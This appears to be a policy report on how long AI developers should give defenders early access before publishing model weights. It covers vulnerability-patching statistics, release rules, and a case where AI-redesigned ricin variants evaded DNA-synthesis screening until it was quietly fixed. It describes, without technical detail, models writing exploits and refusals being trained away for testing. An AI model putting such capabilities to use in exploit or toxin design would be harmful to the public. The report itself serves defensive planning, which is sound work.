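If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker's exploit is ready about three weeks before the patch ships. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the patch ships about eleven days before the exploit is ready. Having a better model than the attacker helps the defender much more than an improvement both sides share. When both sides had the same model, attacks became more frequent as that model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and the defender ended up only slightly better off.

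For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window was 12 rounds (84 days) with one flaw to fix and 24 rounds (168 days) with two. The window probably doubled because a defender with two flaws can still take only one step a week. With two flaws, early access cut the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release.

An 84-day window ends about two weeks after the average patch ships, long before every user has installed it. In the game, the developer does better by not waiting for every user, because each week of delay hurts the developer and an attacker who receives the new model on day 84 may still need weeks to build an exploit.

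#### How firm the result is

Landolt and colleagues repeated the one-flaw calculation for four pairs of successive models. For each pair, they drew 150 random sets of success rates from the range of their estimates.

| Previous and new model | Draws in which early access was best | Median best window | Range covering the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 175 days | 56 to 252 days |
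| o4-mini to Opus 4.5 | 85% | 133 days | 63 to 175 days |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 77 days | 14 to 105 days |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 84 days | 63 to 105 days |

Early access was the better choice in 80 to 95% of draws, but the best length varied a great deal. Even for a single pair of models, it could be two weeks or fifteen weeks.

The success rates are estimates from five copies of GPT-5.1, not measurements. Each copy played a different kind of security expert, read benchmark results, and estimated how often each step would succeed in a week. The spread of their answers determined the random draws. The 95% therefore measures how little their disagreement affects the result, not the probability that early access is right. Because all five are the same model, they may well share the same mistakes.

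The cost of delay is even less well supported. Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05 per round, so a week's delay counts a twentieth as much as a week of attacks on one completely unpatched flaw. They had no public data on this, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which a window of intermediate length is best. Early access remained the best choice across the values they examined for Mythos Preview, but a higher cost of delay made the window shorter. They describe their result as a strategy rather than a precise duration.

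Two other simplifications matter more for someone setting a date. The game has at most three flaws, while Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000. The game also assumes that the model doesn't leak and that attackers can't get a comparable one elsewhere, so they stay one model behind until the developer releases the newer one. If attackers wait 5.5 months on average for a substitute, the chance that they still lack one is 61% after 84 days and 37% after 168. With many flaws, the best window in the game is longer, but attackers are also more likely to get a substitute before a longer window ends.

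Both models do show the value of speed. Landolt and colleagues found that the ability to write and test patches affected the outcome more than any of the attacker's abilities.

### Why 1.72 years is not a recommendation

Commey also calculated the window length that gives the highest welfare. With the baseline values, it is 1.72 years (about 21 months), far longer than the game's best length. Commey warns against treating this as advice, because the calculation allowed at most two years and the result was close to that limit.

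A more basic reason to ignore the 1.72-year figure is that the head start has almost no effect on it. Recipients have a 70% chance of success after one year and 72% after 1.72 years, so the last nine months add only two percentage points. The window also scores only 0.045 higher than immediate safeguarded release on Commey's welfare scale.

| Effect of waiting 1.72 years | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
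| Opportunistic misuse starts later | +0.27 |
| The irreversible loss from publishing comes later | +0.17 |
| The wider benefits of open weights come later | −0.22 |
| Direct cost of delay | −0.17 |
| Contest between sophisticated attackers and defenders | −0.01 |

The gains come from postponing harm, which any delay in publication would do even if no defender used the model. The window is meant to help defenders in their contest with attackers, and its estimated effect on that contest is slightly negative. One cause is that the baseline assumes all defenders can use published weights effectively on the day of release, while early recipients need 146 days on average. This assumption seems to bias the comparison against the window, and a more realistic delay after publication could improve the result.

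The best length also depends heavily on the level of opportunistic misuse, which nobody has measured. When Commey set it low, the best window was usually zero, and when it was high, the best window was always the full two years. In some other cases, a window of a few days and one of nearly two years were almost equally good.

However, Commey proves that if the head start is the only benefit of waiting and every delay has a downside, the best window shrinks towards nothing as attackers get faster at finding substitutes. A developer that wants to wait 21 months mainly to postpone misuse should make that case openly, because it is really an argument for controlled access.

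### Lengths that people have used or proposed

Early access periods so far have been much shorter than 1.72 years. None ended with the weights being published, and several weren't meant for defenders.

| Length | Where it comes from | What the time was for |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's Daybreak organizations before other customers |
| About 12 days | GPT-5.6, June to July 2026 | Trusted partners before wide release |
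| 14 days | Technology companies' request to the White House | Government access |
| Up to 30 days | Executive Order 14409 | Government access before trusted partners |
| 63 days | Project Glasswing to Fable 5 | Partners before a public model of the same class |
| Up to 90 days | Draft of the executive order | Government access before trusted partners |

The 30 days in the US order seem to have come from bargaining. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* describes the number as a compromise between the 90 days in the draft and the 14 that technology companies wanted. According to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which includes the full draft, White House AI adviser David Sacks reportedly warned Trump that a federal review could give China an edge. Neither article mentions an estimate of how long fixes would take.

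Trusted partners start only after the agencies' 30 days, for a period that the order leaves open. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework sets one, because it was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*

The early-access window for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 seems to have lasted until government officials were satisfied with the model, whether or not OpenAI's partners had fixed anything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the model to a small group of trusted partners on June 26 at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the company had permission for a wide release, after more government testing and a series of meetings. OpenAI's next big release moved faster. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Daybreak organizations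 would get Astra first and paying customers would get it "in the coming days".

A developer might not control the length of the window. In July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new frontier models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

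The 63 days between Glasswing's launch on April 7 and Fable 5's release on June 9 come closest to a real defender-first window. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls Fable 5 the first publicly available model of the Mythos class. Anthropic suspended the model in June and, according to Willison (2026), restored it on July 1, so lasting public access began 85 days after Glasswing's launch.

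Landolt and colleagues also happened to use 63 days as their average time to remediate. But if a partner found a flaw in the fifth week, only four weeks remained to fix it, and with Commey's baseline values a 63-day window would succeed only 33% of the time. An open-weight developer would have no safeguards comparable to Fable 5's to rely on if the window failed.

### Choosing a length from measurements

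A developer should start by deciding what it will count as protection, instead of copying one of these numbers. Protection could mean, for example, that a tested patch is installed on 90% of a recipient's exposed machines.

The developer can then measure the deployment rate in a pilot. An older model is good enough, since much of the delay comes from testing and installation rather than from the model. The developer should track every confirmed flaw, including those still unfixed when the pilot ends. Suppose it tracks 50 flaws for 60 days. Recipients fix 20 of them, in 35 days on average, and the other 30 are still open on day 60. The total waiting time is 20 × 35 + 30 × 60, or 2,500 days. Dividing 20 fixed flaws by 2,500 days gives a rate of 0.008 per day, or 2.92 per year, which means an average of 125 days per fix. Counting only the fixed flaws would give an average of 35 days and lead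 to a window that is much too short.

Nobody can measure the attackers' rate in the same way, so the developer should use a low and a high estimate, include an allowance for leaks, and list the dates of any rival releases it expects. It can then turn Commey's formula around to find the length that gives a chosen probability of success, P:

t = −ln(1 − P × (m+s)/m) / (m+s)

With m = 2.92, a target of 50% requires a window of 102 days against the slower attackers (s = 0.95) and 148 days against the faster ones (s = 2.18). A target of 60% would require 150 days against the slower attackers. No window is long enough to reach 60% against the faster ones, because the ceiling in that case is 57%.

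Before settling on 148 days, the developer should check how much the last few weeks add to the chance of success. With the faster attackers, the month from day 60 to day 90 adds 8.5 percentage points, while the month from day 150 to day 180 adds 2.4. Each month brings about the same loss of sales and the same wait for excluded defenders. The developer has to decide when another month is no longer worth it, and this can't be calculated without a figure for the harm that the protection would prevent.

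If recipients need three weeks for contracts and security checks before they can start, the developer should either finish that work before the window opens or make the window at least three weeks longer. The developer should also calculate the length separately for each type of recipient, because a software vendor and a rural hospital will have very different deployment rates, and biological defenses may take years. A window based on the average would be too short for the hospitals, even if it was long enough for the vendors.

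Real repair times also give a rough check on the window's length. Vendors took a median of 42 days to resolve the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2026. In its early report on Glasswing, Anthropic says that flaws are usually published around 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update. Together these come to about 87 days for a flaw reported on the first day. A 30-day window would therefore protect little software that needs a new patch, though it could still be worthwhile for quicker measures, such as switching off an exposed service or adding a rule that detects a known attack.

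If no length gives an acceptable chance, the developer can pay to speed up deployment or aim to protect a smaller set of systems and publish with that limit in mind. If neither option works, it can keep the model hosted.

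## Using the window and deciding when it ends

Once the window opens, recipients have to turn what the model finds into fixes on real machines. They also need to know when the window will end and what could change that date.

### From a model's output to a protected machine

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model wrote an exploit for forging certificates, which browsers and apps use to check that a website is genuine. An attacker could have used the exploit to run a convincing copy of a bank's site. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that wolfSSL had a patch, but fixing a flaw also involves steps before and after writing the patch.

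A possible flaw reported by the model is a candidate until someone reproduces it and judges how serious it is. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical.

Someone also has to remove duplicates, since separate scans can find the same flaw. This is easy to get wrong. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company's count of reported flaws fell between October and November, mostly because many duplicated its other findings.

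The report then has to reach a maintainer who has time to read it. The maintainer writes, tests and ships a fix, as in ordinary disclosure. For a library such as wolfSSL, device makers must also build the new version into their own software before owners can install it.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with counts of flaws in open-source software for most of these steps. The table shows the dashboard's totals for November 2 alongside Mozilla's figures for Firefox 150 and the total Reuters reported for Glasswing partners.

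| Step | Firefox 150 | Anthropic's open-source search | Glasswing partners, April to July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | No figure | 37,966 | No figure |
| Confirmed | 271 | 6,009 | At least 129,000 |
| Reported to maintainers | Not needed | 5,087 | No figure |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | Not needed | 3,635 | No figure |
| Fixed | 271 | 629 | No figure |
| Installed by users | No figure | No figure | No figure |

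Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of Anthropic's candidate flaws, leaving most unchecked, and Anthropic says this human review limits how fast it can report flaws. Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws, partly because it and the firms lacked the capacity to write more reports. Another 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for this.

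The maintainers' backlog matters most for a window. By November they had fixed 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May, but the number still unfixed had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. If the backlog grew steadily, maintainers were fixing flaws at a rate of about 40% of the backlog per year, which implies an average wait of two and a half years. The rate for serious flaws is probably higher, since some of the reports are wrong or describe problems nobody needs to fix. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

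*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) separates the time needed to check every candidate flaw from the time needed to prepare and review fixes for the real ones. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates in a day and 600 are real. If each candidate takes two hours to check and each real flaw takes another seven hours to fix and review, the work comes to 6,200 hours. Ten engineers working 40-hour weeks would need fifteen and a half weeks, longer than a 90-day window. Using a model that found the candidates twice as fast would shorten the total by half a day.

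Organizations that repair their own code can work much faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched in almost seven months. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the fact that the customers control their own code. Opus 4.7 was already on general sale, so having people who could change the code may have mattered more than having the strongest model.

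### What early access has produced

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the clearest success. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it fixed in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. It rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security flaws from all sources.

Pesoli and colleagues describe how Mozilla connected the model to its existing testing system, which ran many searches for flaws at once, generated test cases, removed duplicates, tracked each flaw and checked the patches. Mozilla also controls the code and the release schedule, whereas a hospital with the same model would have neither that control nor such a testing system.

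Other Glasswing partners have reported large numbers of flaws but few totals for fixes. By May, most had found hundreds of severe flaws each. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them severe. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's dashboard leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products, so the count of 629 fixes understates what the program has achieved.

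VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The ledger reveals a flaw's details only after its disclosure period has closed, which probably explains why its count is below the dashboard's 629. Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates is also unfair to maintainers, who have never seen most of them.

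VulnCheck's point about quality is stronger. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic's dashboard shows a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but this covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. A developer running a window should publish the share of reports that maintainers accept, because the reports take up maintainers' time.

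OpenAI doesn't appear to have published comparable totals for Daybreak. The company's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, recommends measuring how many organizations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether their fixes work. These are better measures than a count of flaws, but the letter gives no such figures for OpenAI's own program.

### Whether any of this prevented attacks

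Nobody seems to have published a measure of how many attacks early access prevented. The closest thing is a single case in which Mythos Preview helped a Glasswing bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The fraudster had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, so the case provides little evidence about fixing software flaws.

VulnCheck found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the CVE catalog, the standard public list of software flaws, and knew of only two that attackers had used. The fixes may have stopped attacks on the others, or attackers may never have wanted to use them. The count may also be too high, because at least four of the findings on Anthropic's dashboard have two CVE numbers each.

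Switzerland has confirmed five attacks that used AI agents (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined similar incidents and found that none of the weaknesses were new. The attackers were faster and more persistent, and used cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. If most attacks are like this, recipients might prevent more of them by installing patches that are already available than by searching for unknown flaws.

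A developer could measure prevention better by giving defenders access in stages. It could randomly choose which of several similar hospitals get access first, then pay professional testers to try to break into both groups before and after the first group gets access. If the early group became much harder to break into than the group still waiting, early access probably helped. This would measure resistance to test attacks rather than real ones, but it would be far more informative than another count of flaws.

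### Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse

The US government is trying to take over some of the checking and coordination. In mid-July 2026, the Trump administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 called for. It is based in the Treasury Department, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Officials want it to confirm flaws found with AI, merge duplicates, decide which to fix first and spread the fixes. They also want to keep several organizations from scanning the same software.

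Reports arrive through VINCE, the system CERT/CC already runs for coordinating disclosure. Software sorts them, and CERT/CC's staff then consider which ones to coordinate. In September, CISA began moving to VINCE-NT, a more automated platform (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). The agency also stopped publishing weekly lists of new flaws so it could concentrate on helping companies choose what to fix (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*).

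No results from Gold Eagle seem to be public yet, not even a count of the flaws it has received, confirmed or fixed. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) announced that the initiative had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found the initiative's value still unclear.

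Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unfixed flaws would be a "juicy target". Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor told the publication he thought the private sector was already doing the job well, and that the government should rebuild CISA instead of starting something new. Industry groups have set up at least three projects of their own, including one at the Linux Foundation.

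Gold Eagle also depends on companies voluntarily sharing information. A former government security chief said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that it was unclear how the law would protect a company that reported an unfixed flaw. When Gold Eagle launched, the core legal protections for sharing such information were due to expire on September 30, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

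Gold Eagle could be useful for a flaw that affects dozens of vendors, or for telling a water utility outside the program what to install, but it wouldn't replace direct reports to maintainers. Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline now, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". A developer running a window should also record a baseline on the first day.

### Three rules for ending the window

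A fixed publication date is the simplest rule. Recipients can't delay publication by working slowly, and defenders outside the program can plan for the same day. But the developer publishes even if a flaw in every hospital's firewall is still unpatched. A deadline that looks impossible to meet can also discourage people from trying, as vendors warned Project Zero.

The developer could instead publish once recipients have reached certain milestones, such as these:

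- **Tested fixes:** 90% of the severe flaws confirmed at least 45 days earlier have a tested, released fix.
- **Protected assets:** 90% of recipients' internet-facing machines have the fix, or another working defense if they can't install it.
- **Shared software covered:** recipients have searched every program on a published list with the model, and none has a severe flaw without a fix or a temporary defense.

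Ee and Kraprayoon suggest starting such a list with software that many sectors share, and with services whose failure would do immediate harm, like water and electricity. Devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, should be near the top, because the four flaws that attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in devices of this kind.

Milestones match the purpose of the window better than a date does, but they can reward the wrong behavior. A security company that sells protection based on its exclusive access earns more for every week that someone misses a target. One slow recipient could hold up the release for everybody. Recipients can also raise the percentage of known flaws they have fixed by searching less. If they find 100 flaws and fix 90, they reach 90%. If they then find another 100 and fix 50, they have protected more people, but the percentage falls to 70%.

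Under the third rule, the developer sets a publication date that only certain events can move, and names those events before the window opens. For example, it might plan to publish on day 120. If an outside tester confirms that a rival's open weights match the model on the dangerous task, the developer publishes after a week's warning. If the hosted service is down for nine days, the developer adds nine days. If a program on the shared list has an unfixed severe flaw, the developer can extend the window once, by up to 30 days. If the weights leak, it reviews the plan immediately, since publishing at once can make things worse. The developer must either publish or announce that it won't by day 165 at the latest.

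| Rule | What a recipient gains by finishing late | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nothing | Publication while important systems are exposed |
| Milestones | More time with exclusive access | One recipient delays everyone, or recipients avoid finding flaws |
| Date that moves on stated events | At most one limited extension | Disputes over whether an event has happened |

The third rule seems best for most windows. It keeps most of the pressure of a deadline and uses the milestones only to decide whether to grant a single extension. The developer should open the hosted model to every verified defender during that extension. This would remove the remaining reward for lateness, because recipients would get more time but no longer have exclusive access. It would also let defenders who had been left out start work.

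### Why open-ended extensions are hard to believe

Commey assumes that the developer can commit to its announced date, but a real developer can change its mind. If recipients expect an extension whenever they are unready, they have less reason to hurry and are more likely to be unready by the announced date. An extension then looks sensible.

The developer's interests make what it says harder to trust. Commey describes a private developer as maximizing π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the total harm from release and χ is the share of that harm it takes into account. Suppose publishing today instead of next month would earn a developer $20 million and cause $100 million of extra harm. If χ is 10%, it counts only $10 million of that harm and publishes. Now suppose instead that waiting would earn it $20 million more from hosted sales. It will then extend the window even if the extra month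 protects nobody. In both cases it could give safety as its reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was true.

A vague condition has the same weakness as an open-ended extension. On May 22, Anthropic said it would make a Mythos-class model generally available once it had developed "far stronger safeguards". It released Fable 5 eighteen days later. Anthropic may well have met its condition, but it had not published a test that others could use to check.

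A developer can make its promise to publish the weights more believable by publishing the rules before the window opens and letting an outside panel decide whether an event covered by those rules has happened. It can't promise to publish the weights no matter what it learns, because a late test might show that the model is much more dangerous than anyone thought. But canceling the release is a different decision from extending the window, so a developer that no longer intends to publish should call its program controlled access instead of announcing one short extension after another.

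### The last weeks before publication

#### Warning everyone else

Defenders outside the program should already know the planned date. About a month before publication, the developer should send them a more practical notice through CISA, its foreign counterparts and industry groups. A small hospital could use it to learn which products have important fixes, which fixes to install first, and when to have staff on duty. The notice shouldn't describe flaws that have no fix yet. The developer should also avoid publishing just before a weekend or a major holiday.

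#### Publishing fixes and detection rules

Vendors should release their patches well before the weights come out. A developer could set the cutoff at 45 days before the weights are published, which is the customary gap between a patch and the publication of a flaw's details, and assume that many users will still be exposed to any flaw patched after that.

Detection rules let security software recognize an attack, so they help organizations that can't patch in time. A good rule can also show an attacker where the flaw is, so it should usually come out with the patch or after it. Another option is a temporary shield. In November, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, a free tool that blocks known exploits on running Linux machines without taking the service down, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026). Someone still has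 to test that a shield stops the attack and leaves the service working.

#### Retesting the exact weights

The files that the developer publishes may differ from the model that evaluators tested months earlier. The developer may have trained it further, filtered it or compressed it to run on cheaper hardware. Testers should therefore repeat the tests for dangerous abilities on the final files, both with the refusals in place and after training them away. They should use the best tools that recipients built during the window, since attackers will eventually build similar ones. If the model does much better than in the first tests, the developer should reconsider the original plan before publishing.

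#### Deciding what to do about missed milestones

Recent progress is the best guide to whether an extension would help. Suppose recipients have 200 severe flaws left to fix. If they fixed 120 in the last 30 days, another 30 days could clear more than half of the backlog. If they fixed only 20, the same extension would leave about 180 open, and the developer should turn to paid engineers, temporary mitigations or continued hosting instead.

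If attackers can already get an equivalent model, the developer should publish the weights with a clear warning about what remains unprotected. If they can't, and shared software is still exposed after the one extension, the developer should keep the weights private.

### A one-page release record

After publication, outsiders should be able to check whether the developer followed its own rules, which they can't do from totals alone. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without the details.

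Anthropic's ledger offers a partial solution. For each flaw, the company publishes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file describing the flaw. Changing anything in the file would change the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the file, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the description hasn't changed. The company never removes a hash and leaves corrections visible.

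A hash can't show that a flaw was real or that the developer listed every flaw. An auditor would need confidential access to the full list to check that. With those two tools, a release record could fit on one page:

| Entry | What the developer records | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, and a hash of every published file | Download the files and recalculate the hashes |
| Dates | Planned, latest allowed and actual release dates | Compare them with the plan from the first day |
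| Changes to the date | The event, the evidence and who decided | Compare the event with the list published in advance |
| Recipients | Number by sector and country, with a hash of the full list | Ask the auditor, who has seen the names |
| Flaws | Candidates, confirmed, duplicates, reported, accepted, fixed and installed | Recount the ledger and ask a sample of maintainers |
| Milestones | Each target and result, including those missed | Ask the auditor to recheck a random sample |
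| Leaks and outages | Date, what escaped or stopped working, and the response | Compare with recipients' own reports |
| Warnings | Date and channel of each public notice | Find the notices |
| Final test | Tester, date, hashes of the tested files, and both sets of scores | Match the hashes and repeat any public tests |
| Known gaps | Number of severe flaws still unfixed, and temporary defenses | Check the details once fixes are out |
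| Decision | Publish, extend or keep hosted, with reasons, objections and a named person responsible | Compare the reasons with the entries above |

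## Biology: what early access could do where nothing can be patched quickly

Nobody can update biological defenses overnight the way a software maker can patch millions of machines. If an open-weight model could help someone make a biological weapon, much of the protection would have to come from vaccines, medical tests, stockpiles and cleaner indoor air. Most of these take far longer to put in place than the few months a defender-first window is likely to last. The software that checks orders for synthetic DNA is an exception. Between 2023 and 2025, a small group of researchers found a flaw in it, fixed it in secret and published the result.

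According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Publishing the weights would let users remove such safeguards.

### Recipients and their tasks

Among possible recipients in biology, companies that sell synthetic DNA are the most like software vendors. Laboratories commonly order DNA from these companies, many of which check each order with software that looks for known toxins and pathogens. During an early access window, the makers of that software could use the new model, under tight control, to redesign known hazards and see which designs their tools miss. They could then update the tools before the public had the model.

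Public-health laboratories could use the model to check whether their tests would still detect an altered pathogen, and to build software that detects unusual clusters of cases sooner. Vaccine and drug developers could use it to suggest candidates and to choose which ones to test in the laboratory.

Biodefense agencies would have to find out how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do, and which obstacles would remain, such as the need for practical laboratory skill. They should test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Their findings could show that the developer shouldn't publish the weights at all. This work is unlikely to happen under the US framework for early access, which measures only hacking ability.

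Of these recipients, only the DNA suppliers and their software makers could expect to finish a complete defense in a few months.

### A secret repair to DNA screening

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity. AI tools can change the sequence that encodes a protein while preserving the protein's shape and perhaps its function. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. Horvitz wanted to know whether a toxin redesigned this way would get past DNA screening.

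Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used freely available tools to design thousands of variants of ricin, a plant toxin. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the variants through their screening software, and almost all passed. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the research, dates the pair's internal report to October 27, 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute the report, according to The Tech (2025).

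The researchers told a few trusted people instead, and followed the emergency procedure that security teams use for software flaws without a patch. Wittmann, one of the researchers, recalled on Microsoft Research's podcast *Ideas* (2025) that all the major screening platforms had a fix within one or two weeks.

That fix was for ricin, so the team next tested whether the tools could catch other redesigned hazards. It generated 76,080 sequences from 72 proteins, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Sixty-two of the proteins were toxins and ten came from viruses. Four developers of screening software then ran the sequences through their tools. Nobody made the proteins, but the team used software to predict which variants would fold like the originals and so be most likely to work.

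| Redesigned sequences | Flagged before the updates | Flagged after the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Ricin variants, at two suppliers | Almost none | No separate figure |
| All variants of the 72 proteins | About 23% by one of the weaker tools | 72% on average |
| Variants most likely to work | No single figure | 97% on average |

The figures for all variants come from *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025), and the 97% comes from the project's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues). The four tools differed a great deal at the start. Two already did fairly well, according to an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, and three of the four developers updated their software.

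Around July 2024, the team notified the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and pointed them to the updated tools. It posted the preprint in December 2024 and published the full paper in *Science* on October 2, 2025. Horvitz wrote in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) that the team had waited until the protection was in place and widely adopted.

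#### What screening still misses

After the updates, the tools still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work, and more than a quarter of all variants. Many of the variants missed overall would probably do nothing, because the tools were better at catching designs that closely resembled the original protein's structure. But an attacker needs only one design that gets through and works. The updates also help only when someone screens the order. Screening is voluntary, some suppliers skip it, and some laboratories can make DNA on their own machines.

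The same team tested the updated tools again in 2026, on short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four tools still caught these pieces reliably, and newer versions of the other two improved (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). The team also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that today's design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes an updated screen.

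This reassurance may not last. Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known hazards, so it would miss a working toxin unlike anything in nature if a model could design one. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that software for predicting what a sequence does, whatever it looks like, is not yet ready for use. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, and moving on to more complex hazards later. If a new model made such software necessary, defenders with early access would need a research program before they had anything to install.

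### What made the secret repair possible

Few people had to act. Four software developers could write the fixes, and the consortium could reach more than 40 companies and organizations in ten countries through an existing channel. The fix needed no clinical trial, and scientists ordering DNA didn't have to install anything. The team also measured how much the updates helped by running the same sequences through the old and new versions of each tool.

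DNA suppliers can also stop a dangerous design from being made by refusing the order, even if they have no control over the model that produced the design. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that worked on the project, pointed out in the podcast that a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Software defenders have no equally clear place to stop an exploit.

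As far as anyone knows, the team faced little pressure from real attackers. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience said "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The lack of attempts probably made the secret easier to keep, but it also means nobody can say whether the updates have prevented any harm.

Even so, the embargo covered only the finding. Anyone could already download the design tools, so an attacker could have discovered the same hole on the same day. A defender-first window would let screening companies test their software against a design tool that attackers can't yet use, which wasn't possible in 2023.

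A 90-day window would have been long enough for the first fix but not for the wider test, which took until the following summer. A second round should go faster because the test sequences, contacts and procedure now exist. Diggans wants to repeat the exercise every six months because the tools in the original study are already old. A developer planning a window should ask the screening companies to prepare the test before it opens, so that they only have to add the new model on the first day.

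#### The argument over publication

Wittmann recalled that the team wrote its first paper within a month and then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish and how. Some advisers wanted everything public so that other people could build defenses, while some thought the team should never share the details. *Science*'s reviewers asked for some of the information the team had withheld.

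The compromise was to publish the paper and let IBBIS control access to the rest. The restricted material has three levels: the redesigned sequences, the sequences together with a record of which ones the tools caught, and the software that produced them. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee reviews the request. Anyone it turns down gets the reasons and can challenge them. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running for decades.

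This arrangement works poorly for open weights. The team could publish its conclusions and keep the dangerous files private, but restricting access to those files achieves much less if a developer publishes a model that can produce similar ones.

The team's rule for deciding whom to tell is more useful. It reasoned that it could include anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because keeping the secret from that person would protect nobody. During an early-access window, a developer could share a biological finding only with people who meet that test or who can help fix the problem.

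### How long other defenses take

The best-known target for a faster medical response is the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 backed in 2021. It aims to have a vaccine ready for initial use within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British regulators authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on December 2, 2020, 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Even that was very fast for a vaccine, and it built on years of earlier work on related viruses.

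Designing the vaccine took very little of that time. Moderna, which made a rival vaccine, settled on its design within days of seeing the sequence. Testing the vaccines in people and building up production took most of the following months. A model that designed a vaccine in an hour would barely have changed the date, unless it also helped shorten the trials or make the doses.

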